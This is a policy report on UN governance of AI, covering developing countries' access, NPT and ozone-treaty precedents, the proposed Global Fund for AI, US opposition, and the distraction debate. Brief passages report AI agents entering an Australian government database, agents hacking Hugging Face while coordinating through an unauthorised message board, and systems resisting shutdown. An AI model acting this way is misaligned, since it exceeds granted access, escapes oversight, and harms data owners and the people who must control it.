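Complete independence in AI is unrealistic for nearly every country. The Panel notes that single companies hold at least 80 per cent of the world market at several stages of chip production, including ASML in Europe for the most advanced lithography machines and NVIDIA in the United States for chip design. It suggests that countries may now need to pool their money, data and energy to develop AI. It also thinks wider access to computing would weaken "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support". For most governments, the practical aim is therefore to have a choice of suppliers and enough expertise to judge what they are buying.

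### China's offer to developing countries

China speaks alongside developing countries in the UN, although it is one of the two countries that dominate AI. It drafted resolution 78/311 on capacity-building. In Geneva, its minister of industry and information technology said every country had an equal right to develop AI and benefit from it, and he offered to help other countries develop it. He also promoted Chinese open-source models, such as DeepSeek, as a way to lower the cost.

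China's ambassador, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). China promised to help other countries through the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Speaking for the group, Zambia's ambassador made a related demand that states refrain from unilateral economic measures that break international law. China could use that wording against American limits on chip exports. She also asked countries to cooperate on safety by sharing risk-assessment tools and data from safety tests.

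Later that month in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech at a conference attended by the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). China calls the UN the main channel for AI governance, but Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, reports that China's own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization also launched in July, with 29 signatory countries.

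Open-weight models reduce a country's dependence on their developers. Once a health ministry has downloaded one, it can keep patient data in the country, and the developer can't take the model away. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, which creates a problem for safety rules. But the ministry still needs chips and electricity to run the model, and the developer can decide not to release the next version. A country that replaces an American supplier with a Chinese one still depends on a supplier it doesn't control. Its bargaining position improves only if it can realistically switch between them.

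### Would safety rules freeze the present order?

Developing countries have reason to fear that AI safety rules would make today's inequalities permanent. Critics of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty say it did that. The treaty, in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty commits its members to cooperate on peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. More than fifty years later, all five still have nuclear weapons. India never joined and has long called the treaty discriminatory.

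An AI treaty could have a similar effect. American and Chinese companies would build powerful models under few international restrictions before governments decided that such models were too dangerous to develop without a licence. The established companies could pay for the required tests out of their profits, while a new developer in Nigeria or Indonesia might be unable to afford them or obtain enough chips. The convention that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose would try to keep large amounts of computing power from developers in countries that stayed out, so a government would find it hard to refuse terms it thought unfair.

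The comparison with the nuclear treaty helps to explain why Zambia's group insisted on an equal right to develop AI, and why the G77 asked for "policy space", meaning freedom to choose national policies. However, the G77, China and Zambia did not mention the treaty in their Geneva statements.

Whether a treaty would keep the current leaders ahead depends on what it restricts. Suppose the leading company trains its models with 100 units of computing power and a newcomer uses 10. A limit of 100 units for everyone would stop the leader from pulling further ahead and let the newcomer catch up. A licence costing $50 million would have the opposite effect, because the leader could afford it and the newcomer might not be able to. The closest equivalent to the nuclear treaty would ban new powerful models but let existing ones stay in use.

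The nuclear treaty's defenders also argue that countries without the bomb are safer because few of their neighbours have one. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A poor country could similarly benefit from a rule that stopped anyone from building an uncontrollable AI system, even if it did not help write the rule.

Dangerous and peaceful uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Inspectors can measure whether a country has enriched uranium beyond what a power station needs. But an AI model that helps a scientist design a vaccine might also help someone design a pathogen, so banning the model to prevent the dangerous use could block the useful one too. A promise of access to peaceful AI would therefore be harder to keep than the equivalent nuclear promise, which developing countries already have reasons to distrust.

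### Why poorer countries may be more exposed

Supporters of early safety rules reply that poor countries would be among the worst hit if something went wrong. The Panel found the global South disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse because its countries have less capacity to limit the damage and recover. Balaraman Ravindran, who presented the Panel's work on security in Geneva, added that these countries rely heavily on foreign software.

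Safeguards can also work less well in poor countries. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and their safeguards may miss local forms of crime, such as scams in an East African language that target mobile money accounts. These findings concern misuse and unreliable safeguards, and don't show that poor countries face a higher risk of extinction, which would kill people in every country. The argument is more relevant to catastrophes that people could survive, such as a pandemic, where a country with few hospitals and no vaccine factory would probably suffer more.

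These countries also have the least power to prevent a catastrophe. Malawi would be safer if the United States and China agreed on strict controls and would share the danger if they didn't, but it would have no say in the decision.

A small country's government could reasonably concentrate on access, because its diplomats might obtain a training programme but have little chance of persuading an American company to slow down. That reasoning is weaker for a large group of countries. Small island states influenced the climate negotiations despite producing few emissions, and Guterres made a comparison with climate change in September when he said developing countries should have an equal voice on AI. Interest is growing, according to Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who said 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN this year, up from five delegations four years earlier.

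Some governments ask for both access and control. Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, told the Dialogue that developing states needed their own computing access and research capacity. In the same speech, he said that AI systems must never determine "their own growth path" outside human authority and that voluntary principles were not enough. The two requests overlap because a regulator needs trained staff to test a foreign model for dangerous behaviour.

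### What the Global Fund for AI would do

The G77 wants capacity-building to be a permanent part of international cooperation and to include technology transfer and support for universities, research centres and regulators, as well as short training courses. It also wants financing for this work and a Dialogue that connects governments with people who can help them.

The main financial proposal is a Global Fund for AI, which the Advisory Body recommended in 2024. In the Compact, governments then asked Guterres for voluntary ways to fund AI capacity. The design he set out in July 2025 sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0, where most have no AI strategy and expertise is scarce, to tier 4, where countries build their own advanced models.

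The fund would start with tier 0 countries, helping each one write a national strategy, set up an AI centre, train staff, assemble local data and adapt existing models. Each country would have a small amount of its own computing capacity and rent the rest through the cloud. Guterres estimated that $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries up to tier 1 in two to four years.

The UN classes 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island developing states. If the fund shared $3 billion equally among them, each would receive about $33 million. That could pay for trained officials and a modest computing centre but not a frontier model, so the fund would barely change the shares of computing power in the table above. It would mainly help governments choose, adapt and regulate AI that others had built.

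The money would come mainly from governments and charitable foundations. Guterres also suggested that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. On $1 trillion of transactions, that would raise $100 million to $500 million. He pointed to an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but his proposal is for donations, which companies could stop at any time. Other options include bonds, which would let the fund spend donors' future contributions immediately, and cancelling a country's debt if it invests the same amount in AI capacity.

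A committee of donors, UN bodies, recipients' representatives and other interested groups would direct the fund. Some grants could depend on results, as they do at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. This would make waste less likely but also give donors influence over countries seeking more independence.

Companies could also provide non-cash help through computing time or training, and governments could share data and open models. By July 2026 more than 20 member states had nominated centres for a UN-supported network to exchange expertise.

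### How much money has arrived

Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion in February 2026 and said this was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations. His recommendations to the General Assembly were still to come in July. The UN has apparently given no figure for pledges or payments, so there is no evidence that the fund has any money to spend.

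Other organisations have announced larger sums. A summit on AI in Africa resolved in 2025 to create a $60 billion fund. Guterres warned in his report that several recent announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. He added that 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might receive nothing from the schemes announced so far, even if the African fund covered the whole continent.

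The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are starting to implement their AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries but still have to raise money for it, according to Whitehead's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (2026). In September the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion to improve access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). The pledge equals a third of the UN fund's target, and the foundation, a single private donor, will decide how to spend it.

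## The view that the UN should not govern advanced AI

Developing countries that want computing power and campaigners who want a safety treaty both assume that the UN should help to govern AI. The United States now rejects this, citing sovereignty and innovation. Other critics accept that AI needs international rules, but they doubt that the UN has the money, expertise or authority to make them work, or they think smaller groups of countries would do better.

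### Sovereignty and innovation

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, set out the American position at the Security Council on 24 September 2025. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he said, according to an automatically generated UN transcript. He listed "so-called existential risk" alongside social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations that endanger progress.

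Kratsios argued that too much regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". The point about centralisation has some force. A government that wanted to hold back its rivals would have good reason to seek control of a world regulator that could close any data centre, and the regulator's members would include states that spy on their own citizens. Its mistakes would also be hard to correct, partly because American voters couldn't vote out a UN agency that regulated badly, as they can their own government. A country that bans a useful kind of AI can see from its neighbours what it is missing, but a global ban would remove that comparison and might take years of negotiation to repeal.

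Trump puts more weight on lost growth. In September 2026 he told the General Assembly that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the US Department of Justice would watch AI closely.

#### How the United States has voted

The United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in 2024, under President Biden. In February 2026, the Trump administration insisted on a recorded vote on the appointment of the Panel's 40 members. Its delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

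The Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said had links to a state-owned bank. Newsday reported that America's European allies voted in favor, as did Russia and China.

US officials repeated their objections throughout 2026. At the New Delhi AI summit in February, Kratsios said AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg proposed an alternative he called "innovation sovereignty". Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes it as a partnership of free-market countries, each trying to contribute to new breakthroughs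 instead of building the whole supply chain at home. US officials still saw some value in coordinating with allies on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

#### What the sovereignty argument covers

The argument is strongest against a global regulator, which the UN does not have. The Panel assesses evidence, and the first Dialogue mainly produced a non-binding summary. Kratsios objects partly to what such bodies might become. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The worry has some basis, because the Advisory Body listed developments that might justify an agency with enforcement powers. But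 the United States can veto any Security Council decision and decline to join any treaty, so it could take part in the Panel and the Dialogue without accepting such an agency.

Relying on US authorities to govern AI also raises sovereignty concerns for other countries. The Center on International Cooperation reports that Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australian voters have no more control over the US Department of Justice than Americans would have over a UN regulator.

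American leadership is also less attractive to countries that would have to follow. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, which defends the 2025 speech, took Kratsios to mean that the United States would lead the world in AI "in perpetuity". Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly a year later that nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers. According to *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, by the Korean journalist 정 (2026), he proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model.

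### Whether the UN has the capacity

Governments agreed in the Compact to set up the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Dialogue first met 22 months later. These were the easy steps, since neither body can tell a company what to do.

The Assembly can decide by majority vote when consensus fails, but outvoted states may give the result little weight. On 25 November 2026 its Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI in development. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had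 begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had mainly procedural objections.

The 57 governments that voted against therefore did not all share the American position. The EU supports the Dialogue, and its representative in Geneva called it a "unique moment" because every UN member had gathered to discuss AI governance (EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)). But if governments that want a UN role can't agree on a text about development, they will probably find it much harder to agree on limits for frontier models.

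#### The Security Council's permanent members

Binding decisions would have to come from the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. Guterres has complained that vetoes have gridlocked the Council, according to Fox News' *United Nations holds emergency Security Council meeting after Russian strike*.

Russia's delegate said in September 2025 that an AI race without enough attention to safety could "pose an existential risk to humanity's future", but in the same speech he doubted that AI in general fell within the Security Council's mandate. He also objected that Western states were overrepresented on the Council, and preferred UN bodies in which every country could take part.

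France and China see a larger role for the Council, though the United States could still veto its resolutions. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called the Council "indispensable" for managing new security risks. France argued in September 2026 that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace.

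#### The gap left by military AI

The Panel and the Dialogue deal only with civilian AI, but a navy and a hospital might use the same general-purpose model. The Panel could assess how reliable the model is in the hospital, but not what happens when the navy connects it to weapons.

The exclusion of military AI would matter more if the UN tried to limit the training of frontier models. A government could keep out inspectors with a civilian mandate by declaring a data centre military. Companies that wanted to avoid the limit would have a reason to seek defence contracts. Nuclear inspection already has a similar gap, since inspectors do not monitor military material in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

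Russia wants military AI to stay with specialised disarmament bodies, such as the group of experts on autonomous weapons. But its delegate admitted that these bodies had not yet agreed on basic terminology.

#### Money and staff

The UN's regular budget for 2025 was about $3.7 billion, less than 1 per cent of the nearly half a trillion dollars that Guterres said private investors had put into AI infrastructure in a year. The United States, the government most opposed to UN work on AI, is also one of the UN's main funders. The Stimson Center's *How to Deal with Trump at UNGA 80* puts its share of the regular budget at 22 per cent, which works out at roughly $820 million. The Trump administration's first package of cancelled spending took $1 billion from three UN-related accounts.

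Money also limits who can attend. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured funds for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

The shortage matters more for some jobs than for others. An expert panel that reviews existing research needs relatively few staff. In September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the Panel published a brief describing how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Testing unreleased models or inspecting data centres would take far more people and computing power. Britain alone gave its Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of its AI Security Institute, £100 million in 2023.

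### Summits, safety institutes and US–China talks

Governments already discuss advanced AI in smaller groups. None of the agreements below is a treaty.

| Where | What participants agreed | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and countries should study the risks together | Most UN members; 28 countries and the EU signed |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 16 companies promised to set limits on risk and not to build or release models that exceeded them | Most developing countries; China did not sign the ministers' statement |
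| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries supported inclusive and sustainable AI | The United States and Britain refused to sign |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed voluntary cooperation | More than half of UN members |
| Network of AI safety institutes, launched November 2024 | Members would share research and test models together | China and Russia; Kenya was the only African founding member |
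| US–China talks, September 2026 | Further dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Every other country |
| US–China talks, November 2026 | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Every other country |

Among the alternatives to UN governance, AI safety institutes have the strongest claim to offer something the UN can't, because their staff can run experiments on models. The American and British institutes signed agreements with developers that gave them access to models before release. The nine countries and the EU that founded the institutes' network have tested models in several languages to compare their results. But an institute can usually test an unreleased model only if the developer cooperates, and the network cannot order anyone to withdraw a model.

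The AI summits have become broader and less concerned with catastrophe since Bletchley. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios, who led the American delegation, recalled that Vice President Vance had tried to move the conversation in Paris "from safety to opportunity". The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, invited the heads of frontier AI companies to meet with its leaders in June 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), but China is not a member.

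Russia objects that the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris let a small group of countries decide which uses of AI are responsible. Russia has an obvious interest in weakening Western-led meetings, but its complaint is accurate about Bletchley and Seoul, where few developing countries took part.

#### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the United States and China do not require 193 states to agree, and they include the two countries with most of the computing power. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries held their first AI dialogue under Trump around the time of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026.

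Accounts differ on whether Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) presents the channel as agreed. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports only a decision to continue the dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. Mills also quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments".

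Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Panel and the Dialogue cannot address such decisions. The agreement also goes further than a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target or only approves a list that a machine has produced.

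The leaders also disagreed in Shenzhen about wider rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. China also promotes UN-centred regulation in its "Xiong'an Vision" of October 2026, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026). Bilateral talks can reduce the chance of a misunderstanding between the two countries, but so far they have not limited the models that either one builds.

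### What the ozone, nuclear and climate agreements suggest

Earlier international agreements give some idea of how long binding rules take to establish and what makes them work. The times in the table start from a prominent early warning.

| Danger | Early warning | Binding rules | Years to agreement | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the ozone layer | A scientific paper in 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987, in force 1989 | 13 | 15 |
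| Spread of nuclear weapons | Atomic scientists' warnings in 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968, in force 1970 | 23 | 25 |
| Climate change | A US National Academy of Sciences report in 1979 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997, in force 2005 | 18 | 26 |

The starting points are debatable. Counting from the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1990 would cut the wait for the Kyoto Protocol to seven years.

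#### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Governments negotiating under the UN Environment Programme agreed on cuts in 1987, before scientists had confirmed what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

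A small number of companies made most of the ozone-depleting gases covered by the Montreal Protocol, and they could develop substitutes. The United States had already banned most spray cans that used the gases, so its companies wanted foreign competitors to face similar limits. Members of the protocol restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed out. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay their costs. Every UN member eventually joined.

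Like the chemicals restricted by the ozone treaty, AI comes from a few leading developers, and members of an AI treaty could restrict chip sales to non-members. But the United States wanted the ozone treaty, whereas it opposes global rules for AI. Safer substitutes may also be harder to find. Refrigerators work just as well with a safer gas, but the abilities that make an AI system dangerous can be the same ones that make it useful.

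#### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission to control atomic energy. The United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected this because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working.

The IAEA opened in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that countries did not divert it to weapons. Most countries had no general duty to accept its inspections until the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union, which both feared that more countries would get the bomb, had submitted identical drafts of the treaty in 1967, and the General Assembly endorsed a revised version in 1968.

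The nuclear non-proliferation system has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but has not stopped determined governments. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspectors would probably find a secret AI project even harder to detect.

#### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

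The IPCC, which two UN agencies created in 1988, is the closest precedent for the UN's AI Panel, since it reviews research and has no power to make rules. Governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. It has a small secretariat and relies on scientists who volunteer their time.

The IPCC's first report helped lead to the UN climate convention of 1992, but the convention set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol set limits only for richer countries, and the United States never ratified it. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990. Scientific agreement was not enough to bring emissions down, because economies ran on fossil fuels and each government would have paid for its own cuts while sharing the benefits with everyone else.

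#### Was the UN the cause of the delay?

The ozone and nuclear cases suggest that the choice of forum mattered less than the interests of the leading powers. UN negotiators needed only two and a half years to move from a general convention on the ozone layer to the Montreal Protocol. The UN failed to control nuclear weapons in 1946, when the superpowers disagreed, but helped to produce a treaty once they reached agreement in 1968. Moving negotiations from the UN to a summit would not stop a government from rejecting binding limits.

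Even the fastest of these timetables, thirteen years, may be too slow for AI, since counting from the public warnings of 2023 it would end in 2036. In September 2025 Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. If he is right, a universal treaty could arrive after the systems it was meant to control. The main powers could reach a shorter agreement sooner. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, though it did not limit any weapons.

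### The reply that every state would bear the risk

Supporters of a UN role answer that no other organisation includes everyone a disaster could kill. Bengio told the Security Council in September 2026 that AI beyond human control was a danger no country could contain alone, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). At the same meeting, Liberia's ambassador said the Council could not wait for a collapse before organising a common defence.

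Other countries might not trust Washington and Beijing to decide for them, because most of the people at risk live elsewhere. A project with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected loss of 8 million lives, of which about 340,000 would be American and 1.4 million Chinese. If each government counted only its own citizens, the two together would ignore more than three-quarters of the loss. They would still have good reason to avoid the disaster, but they would also receive most of the rewards of winning the race, so they might accept a risk that the rest of the world would refuse.

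This is a strong argument for giving other states a say, but it doesn't show that the UN could restrain the two leading powers. Kenya's vote in the General Assembly cannot stop a training run in California. Wide membership can make it harder for a developer to escape the rules by moving, and it can give other governments access to the same information.

Australia would not necessarily have learned through an incident-reporting channel between Washington and Beijing that an American company's agent had entered its database. Bengio asked for a common way to define and report AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. These measures would need much less authority than a global regulator,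 although the United States would still have to decide that they did not amount to global governance.

Guterres said in September 2026 that even Cold War rivals had recognised the need to manage a shared existential risk. The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that the United States and China could do this by agreeing on a draft and then taking it to the General Assembly. Other states could ask for something in return, as they did in 1968. They would also have reason to check whether the draft protected them from dangerous AI or the United States and China from competition.

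## Does talk of existential risk draw attention away from present harms?

Many critics say that the attention and money given to existential risk come at the expense of people AI is already harming. Existential risk could crowd out present harms in newspapers without doing so in parliaments, so the table divides the critics' claim into five claims that evidence could support or undermine.

| What existential risk might crowd out | Evidence for the claim | Evidence against it |
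|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People who read about extinction worry less about discrimination or deepfakes | Their worry about present harms stays the same or grows |
| Media coverage | Journalists write less about present harms when they write more about extinction | Coverage of both grows |
| Research funding | Funders move grants or staff away from present harms | The money comes from donors who would not have spent it on present harms |
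| Legislation | Lawmakers drop or delay bills on present harms to work on catastrophic risk | The same lawmakers pass both kinds of bill |
| The agenda of UN bodies | Officials cancel, postpone or shorten work on present harms | That work continues as planned |

A trend alone cannot settle any of these. Work on present harms can shrink because of an unrelated budget cut, and even if it grows, it may grow more slowly than it would have if nobody had mentioned extinction. The best test compares people who differ only in what they have heard about existential risk. Researchers can run this test on members of the public, but not on parliaments or the UN.

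### Public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this question in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis after seeing the results.

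Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, headlines about its immediate effects on society, or headlines about its benefits. They then asked participants how worried they were about various risks. Because the assignment was random, any large difference between the groups' answers probably came from the headlines.

The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as biased decisions and job losses. Participants were also much more concerned about these immediate harms than about existential risk. These results are evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from other harms.

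The experiments cannot rule out a very small effect. Suppose each group has 1,000 people who rate their concern from 1 to 5, with answers that typically differ from the average by about one point. Such an experiment would usually detect a fall of an eighth of a point but could easily miss a smaller one. Reading a few headlines also cannot reproduce the effect of hearing about extinction for several years.

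The more important limit is that Hoes and Gilardi's results provide little evidence about institutions, whose money and staff are scarce in a way that worry isn't. Someone can become more afraid of extinction and stay just as angry about deepfakes, but a minister who assigns six of ten officials to frontier models has only four left for everything else, however worried the minister is about discrimination. The results are also about the public in two rich countries, whereas most UN member states are in the global South.

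### The steps in the distraction argument

Critics usually have institutions in mind. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. Their version has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.
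2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each of the four effects exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

They accept that investment has grown, citing AI Index figures that show funding for generative AI rising almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion. But they think the success of ChatGPT better explains this growth, because it attracted investors and also made more people worry about where AI was heading. They add that some warnings, such as those about AI-assisted biological weapons, do not present AI as all-powerful and so give investors little to be excited about. Even if warnings did attract investment, companies could spend some of it on fixing current problems. There is little evidence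 for this part of the first premise.

The claim about executives is stronger. Swoboda and colleagues agree that executives are prominent and that their lobbying for self-regulation could distract from present harms. They attribute this prominence to the companies' money and power, noting that tobacco and energy companies also dominated policy debates but usually played risks down. Money and power explain why executives have influence in general, but warnings of catastrophe can still add to it. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council on the dangers of frontier AI in September 2026, and the Council would probably not have invited them to discuss a present harm such as biased hiring software.

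Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing on whether companies steer discussion towards the future. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and note that Google took the feature offline. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. From this they infer that OpenAI suppresses discussion of all harms rather than using future ones as a distraction. But a company can apologise for one faulty product, silence its employees and still prefer to talk publicly about future harms, and two examples are too few to show how companies typically behave.

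The example cited on the fourth effect is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill on catastrophic risk from the largest AI models but signed several on deepfakes and other fake content. This is good evidence against the claim that lawmakers cared only about the future, at least in the state where many of the leading AI companies are based.

The second premise assumes that attention is limited, so that more for one subject means less for another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a regulation aimed at present harms can also reduce existential risk. They concede that there may be some distraction. For example, a developer could spend its safety budget on removing biased and toxic material from its training data, which some people who fear extinction would consider ineffective against that danger.

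The paper's conclusion that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported" is fair for 2023 and 2024, the years most of its evidence covers. But it doesn't mean that distraction never happens. As worded, the first premise fails if any one of the four effects is missing. A critic could drop the weak ones and argue that the influence of executives is enough by itself. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, and so is not neutral in this dispute.

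### Media coverage

Both sides can be right about the same coverage if one counts the articles on present harms and the other measures their share of the total. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI's risks in one year, 80 of them on present harms, and 300 two years later, 150 of them on present harms. The share has fallen from 80 to 50 per cent, but the number has nearly doubled. The share matters more when a front page has room for only one story about AI, while the number matters more to someone who needs a reporter to investigate a wrongful arrest.

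Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that Google searches related to AI ethics and current harms had grown or held steady while concern about existential risk was rising. But search data don't show what editors publish. A proper test of news coverage would take a random sample of articles from before and after a major warning, classify them by subject, and compare the results with coverage of a similar technology.

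Coverage of the UN Panel's report in July 2026 shows how much the emphasis depends on the editor. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, began with the lack of any scientific guarantee that AI would stay under human control, then mentioned systems that had resisted being shut down. The technology site Engadget ran its article under the headline *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up with pace* (Moon, 2026). According to eTrade for all, a UN-linked partnership on digital trade, the points Guterres drew from the report were the speed of development, the concentration of power and the persuasiveness of AI-generated falsehoods, and did not include loss of control.

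### Research funding

Charitable funding for work on AI's present effects has grown since the warnings of 2023. In November of that year, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest. In October 2025, ten foundations led by the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network announced $500 million over five years for Humanity AI, a programme covering subjects such as democracy, education and work. These announcements are not a complete record of funding, and some of the money might have gone to similar projects anyway, but they are evidence against a general withdrawal of money from work on present harms.

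Whether spending on existential risk takes money from work on present harms also depends on where the money comes from. If a donor who cares mainly about humanity's survival gives $10 million to research on controlling AI rather than to pandemic prevention, groups that work on discrimination lose no funding. They do lose funding if a government moves $10 million from its equality regulator to a laboratory that tests frontier models.

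Britain's AI Safety Institute is the clearest case of a public body narrowing its work. The government, then preoccupied with frontier risks, set it up in 2023. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Many critics had feared that a well-funded body that grew out of concern about catastrophe would leave discrimination to others.

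However, the same announcement gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, whose subjects include a present harm, the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The British government was therefore choosing security over fairness, not the future over the present. Concern about extinction may not have been the main reason for the change, which came three days after the Paris summit, where the government had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration on inclusive AI.

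### Legislation

In the United States, laws on present harms became more common after 2023, whereas they should have become rarer if talk of existential risk had crowded them out. Stanford University's AI Index counted 49 AI-related laws passed by the states in 2023 and 131 in 2024. In May 2025 a federal law, the Take It Down Act, made it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without the consent of the person shown, and required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress passed no comparable law on catastrophic risk that year.

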